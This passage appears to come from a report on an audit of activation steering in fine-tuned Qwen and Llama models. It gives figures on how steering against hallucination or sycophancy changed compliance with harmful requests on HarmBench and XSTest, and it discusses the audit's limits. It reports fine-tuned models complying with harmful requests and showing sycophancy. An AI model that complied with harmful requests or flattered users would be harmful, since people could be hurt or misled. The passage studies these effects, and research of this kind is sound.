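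Steering had a larger effect on refusals. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, steering against hallucination reduced the smaller Qwen model's compliance from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, the larger Qwen model's from 91.2 to 6.3 per cent, and Llama's from 61.0 to 22.0 per cent. Most of the change came at coefficients up to 1.25, when all three models still scored above 96 per cent for hallucination, so in that range the vector did more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination.

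Much of this apparent gain probably came from repairing damage done by the fine-tuning. Before steering, models fine-tuned on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than models fine-tuned on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data seem to have made the models less likely to refuse. The repair was incomplete. On XSTest, a different set of unsafe prompts, the smaller Qwen model still complied roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the time, and the larger one 37 to 43 per cent.

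Steering against sycophancy had smaller, mixed effects. On Llama, compliance with HarmBench requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. On the larger Qwen model, it was 48 per cent before and after, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42 to 59 per cent. MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.1 points in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed these effects. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prompting also sometimes made models more compliant with harmful requests. In the steering experiments, targeting one trait changed how models responded to harmful requests, sometimes for the better, whereas a vaccine against one disease should not change a patient's resistance to others.

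Each of the audit's results comes from one training run, so small changes such as Llama's rise of 3.7 points could be partly chance. Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, and for the larger Qwen model they chose it by scaling up from the smaller one without testing alternatives. The original researchers steered every layer in their fact-learning experiment, where a coefficient of 1.25 brought hallucination back to its starting level. The two results do not contradict each other, since the training data also differed, but steering more layers might have left less of the traits in the audit. Tang and colleagues also did not test "evil", the trait in the headlines, so the audit did not measure its effect on refusals.
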